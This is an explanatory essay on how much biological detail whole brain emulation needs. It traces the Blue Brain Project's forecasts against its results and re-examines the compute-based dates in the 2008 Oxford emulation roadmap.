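# How much biological detail brain emulation needs, and what that means for forecasts of intelligence

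## What a brain model can contain

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes. Researchers have prototypes for worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, but none is fully biologically accurate, as Schons (2025) notes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. For mammals, they have models of only parts of the brain. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain, and the European Union's Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

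Every brain emulation project has to choose a level of detail, which is the smallest kind of thing its model represents. That could be a brain region, a single neuron, an ion channel in a neuron's membrane or a protein. Finer detail requires more measurements and far more computing, so the choice largely determines how long the work will take. Neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a brain model can leave out, and understanding their disagreement requires some biology.

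### Neurons, spikes and genes

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons, its cell body (the soma) combines them, and its axon, a thin fibre that can run for several centimetres, carries the output away. A synapse is the contact between one neuron's axon and another neuron's dendrite or soma. One neuron in the vertebrate cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others, according to the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues.

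The signals are electrical. Ions, which are charged atoms such as sodium and potassium, have different concentrations inside and outside the cell, and *Equilibrium potential*, a section of the same textbook, attributes the voltage across the membrane to that difference. At rest, the inside sits at about −65 millivolts (mV). When a signal reaches a synapse, the sending cell releases a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which causes channels in the receiving cell to open. Ions flow in and shift the voltage by about 1 mV, upward at an excitatory synapse and downward at an inhibitory one. If the voltage climbs 20 to 30 mV above rest, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about 100 mV that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels down the axon. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that a neuron needs 20 to 50 input spikes within a short window to fire. The spikes of a given neuron look nearly identical,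 so only their number and timing carry information. This is why it is possible to consider drastically simplified models of neurons.

Ion channels are proteins. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into messenger RNA and builds the protein from that copy. Neurons in one brain carry essentially the same genes but copy different ones in different amounts, so they end up with different channels and different electrical behavior. For example, potassium channels built from the Kv7 family of genes open during a spike and take some 40 to 60 milliseconds to close. While open, they hold the voltage down. If the neuron keeps firing, this effect accumulates from spike to spike and the gaps between spikes lengthen. A neuron without these channels would fire faster on the same input. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* (2021) counts more than 300 known types of ion channel. A neuron can alter its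 mix of channels by changing which genes it copies.

Researchers disagree even about which cells are relevant. Gerstner and colleagues leave out glia, the brain's supporting cells, reasoning that they take no direct part in information processing. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that glia might prove necessary, as might hormones, neuropeptides and the diffusion of signalling molecules. They treat this as a question for experiments to settle.

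### Four kinds of information, and why they rarely come from one brain

A complete brain model would need data on the brain's structure (the shapes of its cells and their wiring), gene expression, proteins, and activity over time. Laboratories can measure each of these, but measuring all four in the same animal is harder.

To map a brain's structure, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopy shows synapses well, but it shows very little about which transmitter a cell releases or which receptors and channels it has.

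Researchers measure gene expression from messenger RNA. One common method separates tissue into single cells and sequences the RNA in each, which loses the wiring. Another draws a little fluid from a chosen neuron through a pipette. The RNA is strong evidence of which channels a cell has, but it doesn't show how many there are or where on the dendrites they sit. That requires measuring the proteins themselves. Mass spectrometry can identify thousands of proteins, but usually in ground-up samples. Fluorescent antibodies label proteins in place, but only a few kinds at a time. Expansion microscopy preserves these labels and swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues see it as a way to map wiring and molecules together. As of October 2025, according to Schons, nobody had produced a connectome with molecular annotation.

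Neural activity can be recorded only in a living brain. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond, but typically in only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Calcium imaging, in which active cells light up under a microscope, reaches about a million neurons in mouse cortex but is too slow to separate single spikes in many cell types. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025 no method had captured every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain.

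These methods are hard to combine partly because of the order in which they must be done. Researchers must record a brain while the animal is alive, then kill the animal, slice the brain, and match the recorded cells to those in the slices. Steps that suit one measurement spoil another. Preserved tissue can be imaged for years, while a living brain has to be recorded as it works, through whatever tissue lies in the way, and better instruments may not remove this difference. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that pair wiring with activity from one individual as exceptionally rare, and the few that exist often lack molecular data. Modellers therefore take the wiring from one animal, channel properties from another and average firing rates from a third, then tune the remaining parameters until the model behaves plausibly.

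### Three models of a neuron

How much of this information a model can use depends on its equations. A firing-rate unit can use the least. It drops individual spikes and keeps only the number per second:

τ dr/dt = −r + F(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ)

Here r is the neuron's firing rate and r₁ to rₙ are the rates of the n neurons that send it signals. The weights w₁ to wₙ represent the strengths of the synapses, and are positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones. F converts total input into a firing rate; a common choice is zero below a threshold γ and the input minus γ above it. The time constant τ sets how quickly r moves towards the value given by F.

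*Network Models*, a chapter of Dayan and Abbott's textbook on theoretical neuroscience, gives a statistical argument for leaving individual spikes out of a brain model. When a neuron sums many unrelated inputs, the average total grows in proportion to their number, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 makes the scatter ten times smaller relative to the total, so the exact timing of any one spike hardly matters. The argument fails when many inputs fire in synchrony, because their fluctuations then add up instead of cancelling.

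The leaky integrate-and-fire model, the usual point neuron, restores the spikes but gives the cell no shape. Gerstner and colleagues derive it in the section *Integrate-And-Fire Models* from elementary electricity. The membrane insulates well, so incoming charge builds up on it as on a capacitor. It also insulates imperfectly, so some charge leaks away as through a resistor. An input current I splits between the two routes, I = u/R + C du/dt, which rearranges to

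τ du/dt = −u + RI

where u is the voltage above rest, R the membrane's resistance, C its capacitance, and τ = RC the time the voltage takes to lose about two thirds of its height once input stops, around 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron. When u reaches a threshold θ, the program records a spike and sets u back to a lower value, here zero. The spike itself is a bookkeeping entry. The currents that produce it in a real cell "do not form part of the model", in the words of *A review of the integrate-and-fire neuron model* (2006).

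A constant current makes a simple worked example. The voltage then follows u(t) = RI(1 − e^(−t/τ)), rising steeply at first and levelling off at RI. Setting u equal to θ gives the time T of the first spike:

T = −τ ln(1 − θ/(RI))

Heeger's *Integrate and Fire Model of Spike Generation* (2000) uses a capacitance of 0.2 nanofarads and a resistance equivalent to 50 megohms, which give a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds. The threshold is 15 mV above rest. A current of 0.6 nanoamperes (nA) would eventually raise the voltage by 30 mV, twice the threshold, so the time to the first spike is T = −10 × ln(0.5), or about 6.9 milliseconds. If the cell then rests for 4 milliseconds after each spike, as Heeger assumes, it fires about 92 times a second. At 0.4 nA the first spike takes 13.9 milliseconds, and at 0.3 nA or less the cell never fires.

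Heeger finds the model's curve of firing rate against current remarkably close to that of real cortical cells. He also points out that the model fires too regularly. Neurons in a living cortex fire irregularly, and modellers have to add noise to get anything similar.

The third model includes the channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published it in 1952 after experiments on the giant axon of the squid. In the notation of Gerstner and Kistler (2002), in *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, slightly adapted, it reads

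C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the membrane voltage, C the capacitance and I the injected current. Each of the other terms is a current through one kind of channel: sodium (Na), potassium (K), and a leak (L) that covers the rest. The g's are maximum conductances, the flow with every channel open. The E's are the voltages at which each current would stop, about +50 mV for sodium and −77 mV for potassium, so sodium pulls the voltage up and potassium pulls it down. The gating variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels are open. Each obeys an equation of the same form,

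dx/dt = α(V)(1 − x) − β(V)x

with x standing for m, h or n, α for the rate at which closed gates open and β for the rate at which open gates close. Both rates depend on voltage, and Hodgkin and Huxley fitted them to their squid data.

The lecture notes *HH model* list fitted rates for the sodium gates, which show how a spike arises. The gate m settles near 0.05 at −65 mV and near 0.5 at −40 mV. Because the equation uses m cubed, the sodium conductance can rise more than eight hundredfold between those voltages. Sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further, which opens still more channels. At −40 mV, m responds in about half a millisecond, whereas h, which shuts the channel, takes about 2.5 milliseconds. The spike grows until h closes the sodium channels. Potassium then flows out, and the voltage drops below rest.

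These four equations describe one patch of membrane. A compartment model divides the neuron into many patches and adds to each a current from its neighbours, proportional to the difference in voltage. A cell with 1,000 compartments needs 4,000 coupled equations, even with only the squid's few channel types, while the point neuron needs one. Each further channel type adds gates, conductances and parameters that modellers have to measure or guess.

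The added detail changes behaviour. Gerstner and Kistler show that a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron can fire when an inhibitory current stops, with no excitatory input. The basic point neuron cannot do this, because its voltage only drifts back to rest. They also find that the current needed for a spike depends on the size of the step in input, so the simpler model's fixed threshold is an approximation. It is much harder to say whether such differences matter once thousands of neurons interact.

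Hodgkin and Huxley's success is evidence that a model can leave out some biological detail and still work. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* reports that their papers never mentioned ion channels. They described changes in the membrane's permeability mathematically, without committing to any particular structures as the cause. Experimenters did not confirm that the channels existed until 1976, according to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*. Hodgkin and Huxley had therefore modelled the spike accurately a quarter of a century before anyone observed the molecules responsible for it. When a summary of small-scale events is enough to predict larger ones, this is called scale separation. It held for the squid's spike, but that does not settle whether it holds for learning or for a whole brain.

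### Simulation, emulation and three different goals

A model can reproduce a brain's outputs without reproducing the processes that cause them. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) uses the word emulation only for models that reproduce the causes. Formally, it defines a system as having a state, a rule that turns the present state and input into the next state, and an output that depends on the state. A model simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs. It emulates the system if its internal rule is also the same, apart from a relabelling of the states. The paper relaxes this standard for brains because they are noisy and probably chaotic. A model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise would be good enough, even if its moment-by-moment activity diverged from the original's.

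Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could pick up the writer's style and opinions and produce convincing new entries. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They reason that a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages. More text, or years of video, would narrow the range of possible brains. Nobody knows whether more data would ever narrow the range to one brain, which matters most for situations the training data never covered.

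Whether a model emulates a brain or only simulates it also depends on the level of detail, so a claim of emulation is incomplete unless it names the level. A network of point neurons with a real animal's wiring might emulate the brain at the level of spikes while only simulating its ion channels. Zanichelli and colleagues set a higher minimum for emulation, requiring neurons with compartments.

The level of detail a brain model needs depends on what the model is for. Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate this with ordinary computers. An emulator can reproduce the result of a calculation without modelling the old machine's circuits, but it may have to model the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect. People have at least three goals in modelling brains, and they often conflate them.

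One goal of brain emulation is to copy a particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as such a copy if its activity is closer to the original brain's than to any other brain's, and if it keeps most of the original's memories and skills. If memories are stored largely in the strengths of individual synapses, as most neuroscientists believe, the copy needs that brain's own wiring and synaptic strengths, and an average over other brains would not be enough.

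Another aim is to model a typical brain, one that shows the full range of behaviour and learning of its species but doesn't reproduce a particular individual. Modellers can then pool measurements from many animals and generate the wiring from statistical rules. They may still need neurons as detailed as those in a copy of an individual's brain, because a model that learns normally has to reproduce the mechanisms of learning accurately.

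The remaining goal is intelligence by any means, which needs no biological fidelity. Schons gives the example of large language models, which now surpass people at many cognitive tasks with an architecture quite unlike a brain's. The units in artificial neural networks resemble firing-rate units but usually lack a time constant. If such machines can do the work that people hoped to get from an emulated brain, the difficulty of measuring proteins at synapses may delay copying a person by decades without affecting when machine intelligence arrives.

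## Blue Brain and its timetable, from 2005

The Blue Brain Project began on 1 July 2005 as a collaboration between IBM and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). In a February 2006 article, the project's leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, set out a plan to simulate mammalian brains in close biological detail and eventually study how intelligence emerges in them. The project used an IBM Blue Gene/L computer with 8,192 processors and a peak speed of about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about 45,000 times slower than an exascale machine.

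Markram proposed to start with a single column of rat cortex, a cylinder about 0.5 mm across and 1.5 mm high. He expected it to hold about 10,000 neurons and between 10 and 50 million synapses. He thought a much smaller piece would be too little, because each neuron receives input from thousands of others. He chose the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, of rats about two weeks old, largely because his laboratory had spent ten years recording from this tissue and its cells are unusually easy to see under the microscope. Mice would have allowed more genetic experiments, but their neurons are too small for the dendrite recordings the plan required.

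The best comparable model at the time, by Roger Traub and colleagues, had 3,650 neurons of about 100 compartments each. Blue Brain's software could handle up to 10,000 compartments per neuron, with more than a dozen kinds of ion channel in each. Genes and proteins other than ion channels would be added later. The model would combine measurements from many rats, so Markram was aiming for a typical column rather than a copy of one animal's.

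### Building a column from its cells

Markram listed the measurements he considered the minimum. For each type of neuron, modellers need to know its three-dimensional shape, its ion channels and where on the cell they sit, its electrical behaviour, and how common it is. For every pair of types, they need to know how often the neurons connect, how many synapses each connection has, and which part of the axon meets which part of the target cell. They also need to know the strength and chemistry of those synapses, and how they weaken or strengthen when spikes arrive in quick succession.

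Researchers build the model from neuron shapes obtained from slices of brain. Because slicing cuts off branches, software first repairs the shapes. It then uses the statistics of each class of neuron to generate variants, so that thousands of model cells don't share a few identical shapes.

Next, a program inserts Hodgkin-Huxley models of ion channels into each shape and adjusts the amount of each channel until the model cell fires like the recorded cells of its type. Studies of gene expression in single cells help narrow the choice of channels from more than 20 channel genes. Markram estimated that fitting 10,000 neurons individually would take about 10,000 days by existing methods, and that Blue Gene could do it in one day.

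The program then places the cells in their layers, in the measured proportions, and looks for every point where an axon touches a dendrite. It shifts and rotates the neurons until the pattern of touches matches the statistics from real tissue. This search took more computing than the simulation. The program then uses measured connection probabilities to choose which touching neurons to connect, and turns the touches between them into synapses. Each synapse gets a strength and a behaviour drawn from recordings of that pair of cell types.

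To simulate the column, the computer assigns one neuron to each processor and sends spikes between processors as messages, each delayed according to the length of axon the spike would travel. Researchers compare the resulting activity with experiments, then refine the parts.

Blue Brain predicted the simulated column's wiring from the shapes of the cells and average connection rates, without mapping which neurons connect to which in a real column. The project could therefore start decades before anyone had a connectome of a mammal's brain, but everything the simulated column did would depend on how good that prediction was.

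### Markram's case against point neurons

Point neurons would have made most of this work unnecessary. Markram accepted that they were useful for exploring ideas, but objected that "there are always many ways to engineer a function". Suppose two modellers each build a network of point neurons that reproduces a rhythm recorded in the cortex, one using slow inhibitory synapses and the other using delays between excitatory cells. Both match the recording, so it can't show which of them works as the cortex does. If every part of a model corresponds to something in the tissue, an experimenter can check each part by measuring its counterpart.

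This is a good argument about explanation, but biological detail only narrows the choice of models, and only to the extent that somebody has measured it. Several mixtures of ion channels may reproduce a cell's spikes equally well when the fitting program searches for one. Modellers who tune a compartment model's many parameters until the network behaves plausibly have again found one of many ways to engineer a function, with much more effort.

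The argument also gives no reason to stop at cells and channels. Different arrangements of molecules could produce the same channel behaviour, and a cellular model can't show which arrangement is right. Markram ruled out simulating atoms because the fastest computers then took days to simulate a microsecond of protein folding. He added that models at the molecular or cellular level can capture the processes below them. He therefore accepted scale separation below the cell but rejected it above. His evidence for drawing the line there came mainly from Wilfred Rall, who had shown how branching dendrites change the way a neuron combines its inputs. Rall's work establishes that shape matters to a single cell, but not that it matters to a large network's behaviour.

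If anything, the argument suggests that intelligence does not need biological detail. If many designs can perform a function, an engineer who wants only the function can pick the cheapest one.

Markram made a separate argument about intelligence, contrasting biology with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997 by considering 200 million moves a second. He called this "linear intelligence" because adding more rules to such a machine never changes the kind of thing it does. He wrote that molecules have qualities that atoms lack, that cells have qualities that molecules lack, and that interacting neurons might produce further leaps of this kind. But he presented this last idea as something to test with the simulation, so it isn't evidence that the simulation was necessary. The leaps might also occur in networks of much simpler units, and large language models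 are fairly strong evidence that intelligence in general doesn't require dendrites or ion channels.

### The dates

Markram wrote that the time needed to build a model of the brain depends on the level of detail it captures. His estimates follow that rule:

| Model | Estimate in 2006 | Year implied |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex, point neurons | already feasible | 2006 |
| Column, cellular detail | within 2 years | 2008 |
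| Neocortex, cellular detail | within 5 years | 2011 |
| Column, molecular detail | probably within 5 years | 2011 |
| Whole brain, cellular detail | probably the next decade | 2016 |
| Biochemical pathways linked to the genome | probably within 10 years | 2016 |

Replacing point neurons with detailed cells delays the neocortex by five years, and adding molecules to the column delays it by another three. Markram estimated that his Blue Gene could run either 100,000 complex neurons or 100 million simple ones, about as many as a mouse has. Simulating a human brain at the column's level of detail would take about a million times more computing power, though he hoped that better algorithms and special chips would close much of the gap.

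He had already built a first version of the 10,000-neuron column when he wrote the article. The two years were for refining and calibrating it.

Markram also admitted that he might be wrong by "a decade or two", which he considered a blink of an eye in the history of civilisation. That margin is up to twice as long as the forecast and could move the date from 2016 to 2036, so the estimate for a whole brain hasn't strictly failed yet. He didn't specify which mammal's brain would take a decade, although he expected detailed models of the human brain "in the near future". He was a little more guarded in May 2006, when Fitzgerald (2006), in *Mind over matter*, reported him conceding that an accurate simulation of the brain was more than just a few years away.

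In July 2009 Markram told the TED Global conference in Oxford that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years". The public forecast was now for a human brain by 2019, without the earlier margin. Fildes reported the speech for BBC News in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, including a promise that, if the team succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED to give a talk.

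Later in 2009, Dharmendra Modha, a researcher at IBM, announced that his team had written a program that simulated a cat brain. According to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, Markram challenged this in an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer. A neuron count is hard to interpret without knowing how detailed the simulated neurons are. By Markram's own figures, one machine could run a thousand times more simple neurons than detailed ones.

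The film-maker Noah Hutton believed the ten-year forecast and spent about a decade making *In Silico*, a documentary about Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, as Brain Inspired's *BI 147 Noah Hutton* recounts. The ten years ended in 2019 without a simulated human brain.

### What the project delivered

The refined column appeared in October 2015, seven years late. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) described a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres, almost exactly that of the cylinder in the 2006 plan. But the model had about 31,000 neurons, three times as many as Markram had expected. This piece of cortex was unusually well studied, yet even a basic estimate, the number of cells, had been badly wrong.

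The paper also shows how slowly the measurements accumulated. The team had recorded from more than 14,000 neurons. Of these, 2,052 were stained well enough for experts to classify them by shape, and the team traced 1,009 into digital form. They distinguished 55 types of neuron by shape and layer, and 207 when they included electrical behaviour. Fifty-five types make 3,025 possible pairings of sender and receiver, and experimenters had never studied a large proportion of them, so an algorithm had to fill the gaps with general rules about how neurons connect. The result had about 8 million connections, roughly one in every 120 possible, and about 37 million synapses.

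Markram and colleagues report that the model reproduced the results of a range of experiments on brain slices and living animals, though they hadn't tuned its parameters to match them. It could also switch sharply between synchronous activity, in which many neurons fire together, and asynchronous activity, in which they fire more independently. Agreement without tuning is better evidence for a model than a fit produced by adjusting it to get the right answer. But the experiments measured the activity of a patch of tissue. Nobody had tested whether the model could perceive or remember anything, so its success is weak evidence about which details perception and memory need.

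The 2015 circuit left out much biological detail. The team had too little data to classify neurons by their genes or proteins, so the circuit lacked the molecular detail that Markram had expected by 2011. They omitted two types of cell in the deepest layer because they didn't have good stains, and used cell shapes from neighbouring layers for a few rare types. The 2006 plan had included synapses that change with experience, and eventually glia and blood vessels, but the circuit had none of these.

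The model also lacked the rest of the brain. The 2006 plan assumed that a column was large enough to sustain its neurons, but most of a cortical neuron's synapses come from farther away. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, published in 2024, describes simulations of 211,712 neurons, about 21 times as many as Markram had planned for the column, but even these neurons lacked most of their synapses. The researchers made up for the missing input by injecting random fluctuations into every cell body and adjusting them until the network fired at realistic rates.

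Later models were much bigger. By 2019 Michael Reimann and colleagues at Blue Brain had placed about 10 million neuron shapes in a model of the entire mouse neocortex and predicted the synapses between them (*A null model of the mouse whole-neocortex micro-connectome*). The result was a statistical wiring diagram, so it didn't meet the 2011 target of a working neocortex with detailed cells.

The largest of these models to run with detailed cells covers most of the rat's somatosensory cortex. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, about 140 times larger than the 2015 circuit. Although computing power had grown enormously over the decade, the neurons are copies or variants of just 1,017 traced shapes, compared with 1,009 in 2015. The team also had to fill gaps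 with data from mice, adult rats and neighbouring parts of the cortex. This suggests that a shortage of measurements delayed the project at least as much as a shortage of computing power did.

Isbister and colleagues address the worry that a model with so many parameters can be made to produce any result. Once they have fitted a parameter at one biological level, they don't change it at a higher one. For example, they set the strength of a synapse to match recordings from pairs of cells, and keep that value even if the whole network then behaves unrealistically. Only ten parameters remain free at the network level. Nine set the strength of the input from the rest of the brain to different groups of neurons, and one sets how noisy that input is.

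With those ten numbers fixed, the team recreated five laboratory studies, two of which they had used for calibration. In one of the other three, experimenters studied how cells in layer 4 of the cortex influence cells in layers 2 and 3. They couldn't block only the connections between the two groups in a living animal, so they silenced nearly all of the layer 4 cells. In the model, Isbister and colleagues could block just those connections, and they got almost the same result, which suggests that the influence is direct. A detailed model is good for this sort of question, which would be awkward to study with a network whose units don't correspond to particular cells.

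But in another recreated study, the model did not reproduce how one class of inhibitory neuron had responded to visual contrast in the laboratory. When the researchers ran the entire region, it stayed stable only at low firing rates. Cells in its more active areas fired at about 30 to 35 per cent of the rates reported from living animals, and pushing them further sent the whole network into synchronised bursts. Isbister and colleagues argue that the reported rates are too high because electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons. They may be right, but a defect in the model could produce the same discrepancy.

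The Blue Brain Project ended in 2024, before this work was published in its final form. It had not produced a cellular model of a whole brain or a molecular model of a column. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Markram says that about 1,100 scientists took part over the years and wrote more than 12 million lines of software. The software and two decades of data passed to a new foundation, the Open Brain Institute, which gives them away. The missed dates show that the detail Markram chose was hard to model, but not whether a brain model needs it.

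### What the shape of a neuron determines

Reimann, now the Open Brain Institute's chief scientific officer, has spent more than a decade on the step that turns touches into synapses. In an interview for The Transmitter's *The structure-function relationship in cortical networks* (October 2026), he explained that the shapes of neurons strongly constrain how they are wired together. A synapse can form only where an axon comes close to another cell, and each axon passes through only a small part of the surrounding tissue.

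An axon that reaches one distant neuron must have grown in that direction, so it probably reaches that neuron's neighbours too, a pattern that average connection rates miss. In *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture*, Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2026) first checked this in a model built from rat neurons, counting every touch between cells as a connection. For pairs of cells more than 250 micrometres apart, the chance of a touch was below 20 per cent overall, but almost 40 per cent if the axon also touched the target's nearest neighbour. They then found the same pattern in an electron-microscope reconstruction of mouse visual cortex, using 1,680 neurons whose axons people had checked for errors. Udvary, Harth and colleagues (2022) had already concluded that neuron shape is a major source of the cortex's specific wiring.

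Shape leaves much unexplained, though. Only 5 to 10 per cent of the connections that shape makes possible exist. Real networks also contain more groups of tightly interconnected neurons than models built from neuron shapes do. Reimann and colleagues think plasticity probably accounts for some of the difference, citing a simulation study that predicted learning reinforces these groups.

Having found the rule, they could reproduce its effects without modelling the neurons' shapes. Their algorithm treats each neuron as a point. It first links any two neurons within a distance d of each other with probability p. It then imitates a growing axon. From a starting neuron, the axon spreads to an average of q linked neighbours, then from those to an average of q more, and so on, trying each neuron only once. When a step reaches no new neurons, growth stops, and the starting neuron connects to every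 neuron the axon reached. Distant connections therefore come in clusters, as they do in the cortex.

After some corrections for direction and cell type, these networks closely matched the mouse data. They had about the right number of connections at each distance, the right spread between sparsely and densely connected neurons, and nearly the right number of tightly connected groups. A rule based only on distance did not reproduce the spread, and a rule by which well-connected neurons attract further connections did not reproduce the number of connections at each distance. The algorithm can wire 20,000 neurons in under five seconds on a laptop, and Reimann and colleagues recommend it for networks of point neurons.

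For this one purpose, Blue Brain's successors have shown that modellers can leave out the neuron shapes that the 2006 plan treated as essential. They needed detailed models to discover that, which partly vindicates Markram's approach as a way of doing science. Shape may still matter for other purposes, such as combining inputs in the dendrites.

The result also covers only connections between excitatory neurons. Inhibitory neurons connect more selectively, some mainly near the cell body and others mainly to other inhibitory cells, and shape alone doesn't predict these preferences. When Isbister and colleagues rewired their model to include them, they had to recalibrate its outside input, and responses to stimulation grew stronger in the upper layers and slightly weaker in the deeper ones. Reimann and colleagues suggest that their algorithm could handle such preferences by treating a neuron's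 molecular class as an extra dimension of its position, so that an axon spreads more easily between suitable classes.

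## How the 2008 Oxford roadmap turned detail into dates

Markram based his dates on his own sense of how quickly his project could work. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried instead to calculate dates in steps that other people could check. Their report, which grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007 with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing, examined how to copy one particular human brain by scanning it.

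*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* assumed that nobody would have to understand how the whole brain produces thought. A programmer would need only a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If a certain rhythm of activity matters for perception, for example, a correct model of the neurons will produce it whether or not the programmer knows what it is for. This assumption makes the calculation possible, because people can count a brain's parts long before they can explain how those parts produce thought.

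### From a level of detail to a year

The method starts with a level of detail. It multiplies the number of things a model at that level has to track in a human brain by the number of arithmetic operations needed to update one of them and the number of updates per second. The product is the computing speed, in FLOP/s, that the model needs to run as fast as a real brain. The method then extends the historical trend in computer prices to estimate when a chosen budget will buy that speed.

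If the budget buys speed P in year t₀, and the speed it buys grows tenfold every D years, then it will buy the required speed C in year

t = t₀ + D log₁₀(C/P)

Because of the logarithm, a tenfold mistake in C moves the date by only D years. Sandberg and Bostrom put this at about five years and concluded that rough counts would do. But they had two candidates for D. The speed that a dollar buys had been growing tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for ordinary commodity computers, so they printed two sets of dates. These are for a budget of $1 million:

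| Level | What the model tracks | Number of things | FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Brain regions | 10^5 regions, 10^7 connections | no estimate | – | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Electrophysiology (voltages and ion channels) | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
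| 6 | Metabolites and transmitters | 10^18 concentrations | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression | 10^19 concentrations | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Positions of complexes in the cell | 10^21 states | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |
| 11 | Quantum states | about 10^26 atoms | no estimate | – | – |

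Level 1, which the table omits, is classic AI and doesn't model any part of the brain. The coarsest brain models have few parts, but each behaves in complicated ways that a programmer would first have to understand. The finest models need only the rules of simple physics, but they have to track an enormous number of parts.

The row for electrophysiology assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, or 10^15 compartments in total. At 10^3 operations per update and 10^4 updates a second, the model needs 10^22 FLOP/s. For proteins, the table assumes ten times as many compartments and a thousand proteins and metabolites in each, which multiplies the computation required by 10^4, to 10^26 FLOP/s. At 3.7 years per tenfold increase in computing power, the added detail delays the date by about 15 years, from 2033 to 2048. On the commodity trend, the delay is about 25 years, from 2068 to 2093.

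But much of that delay comes from updating every protein 10,000 times a second. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that gene expression changes over minutes to hours, so a model could update it less often. Updating all the chemicals once a second would take only about 10^22 FLOP/s, no more than the electrophysiology, and would remove most of the 15 or 25 years. Some chemical processes in neurons take less than a millisecond, so no program could update them all this slowly. Still, the computing power needed for molecular detail is much less certain than it appears in the table.

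The table also contains arithmetic errors. For spiking neurons, it lists 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 10^3 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s, but the printed total is 10^18. The electrophysiology figure seems ten times too high. Its label gives 10^3 operations per millisecond for each compartment, which would come to 10^21 FLOP/s rather than the printed 10^22. An appendix gives only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for almost the same model, apparently because it counts the operations for one millisecond as the total for a second.

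Each tenfold error shifts the date by only four to six years, as the authors said, but these two errors compound. With both corrected, going from spiking neurons to detailed ones multiplies the computing required by a hundred instead of ten thousand. The delay for the extra detail then falls from 14 years to about 7 on the supercomputer trend, and from 26 to about 13 on the commodity trend.

Spending $1 billion instead of $1 million buys a thousand times as much computing power, which brings the dates forward by 11.1 years on the supercomputer trend and 19.1 on the commodity trend. An emulation at the electrophysiology level would then arrive in 2022 on the first trend or 2049 on the second. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so a mouse model should become affordable at $1 million in about the same years. Running the human model at a thousandth of its natural speed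 would bring the dates forward by the same amount again, though a second of thought would then take nearly 17 minutes.

Memory was a smaller problem. Emulating a human brain at the level of spikes would take about 8,000 terabytes, and including ion channels would raise that to about 10,000. The two figures are close because synapses or compartments account for most of the total in both cases. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy either amount by 2019.

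In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if a model of the brain's electrophysiology is detailed enough. On the trend for commodity computer hardware, that date holds only for a project with about $1 billion to spend.

### Which level would be enough

Each date in the table is the year when somebody can afford a model at that level, assuming such a model would work. That assumption depends on scale separation.

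Sandberg and Bostrom take the idea from the study of complex systems. Atoms in a laser interact with light in complicated ways, but a few equations for the growth and decay of the beam's modes predict the laser's behaviour without tracking individual atoms. Similarly, an engineer can treat the voltages in a computer as zeros and ones. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies keep changing the large ones, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow in detail without also modelling the small-scale flow.

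In a brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, if a simple rule for how its strength changes can replace the chemistry inside. It might also be a little lower, where concentrations could replace individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it less likely that a model could replace whole columns of neurons with single units. They cited an experiment in which stimulating one neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. That is evidence against leaving out individual neurons, but it doesn't show that a model needs to include their ion channels.

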